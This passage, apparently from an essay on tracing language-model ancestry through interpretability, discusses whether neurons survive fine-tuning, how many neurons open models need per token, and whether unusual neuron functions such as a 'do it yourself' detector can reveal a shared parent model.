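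The function must also survive fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model and conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions from the original training. If this holds widely, a child model's neurons would be a good guide to its parent's. But a new behaviour could come from old neurons in a new combination, and a list of neurons would not show which combinations the parent used.

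Researchers still dispute whether the neurons of large models are simple enough for such a list. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata and Tigges, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5 per cent, or about 286,000. This does not refute the 90 per cent estimate, which has yet to be tested directly, because a model could need a great many neurons that each have one job. But an investigator would have to describe and compare a very large number of neurons.

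Zhu and colleagues' exact tests fail when, for example, a model's neurons have been reordered. A neuron's position is then no evidence of shared ancestry, but an odd combination of functions could be. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Two models with this neuron might have inherited it from a common ancestor. But "diy" naturally links "iy" to "do it yourself", so another network could have developed the same neuron independently. Researchers would have to look for it in unrelated models before treating it as evidence of ancestry.
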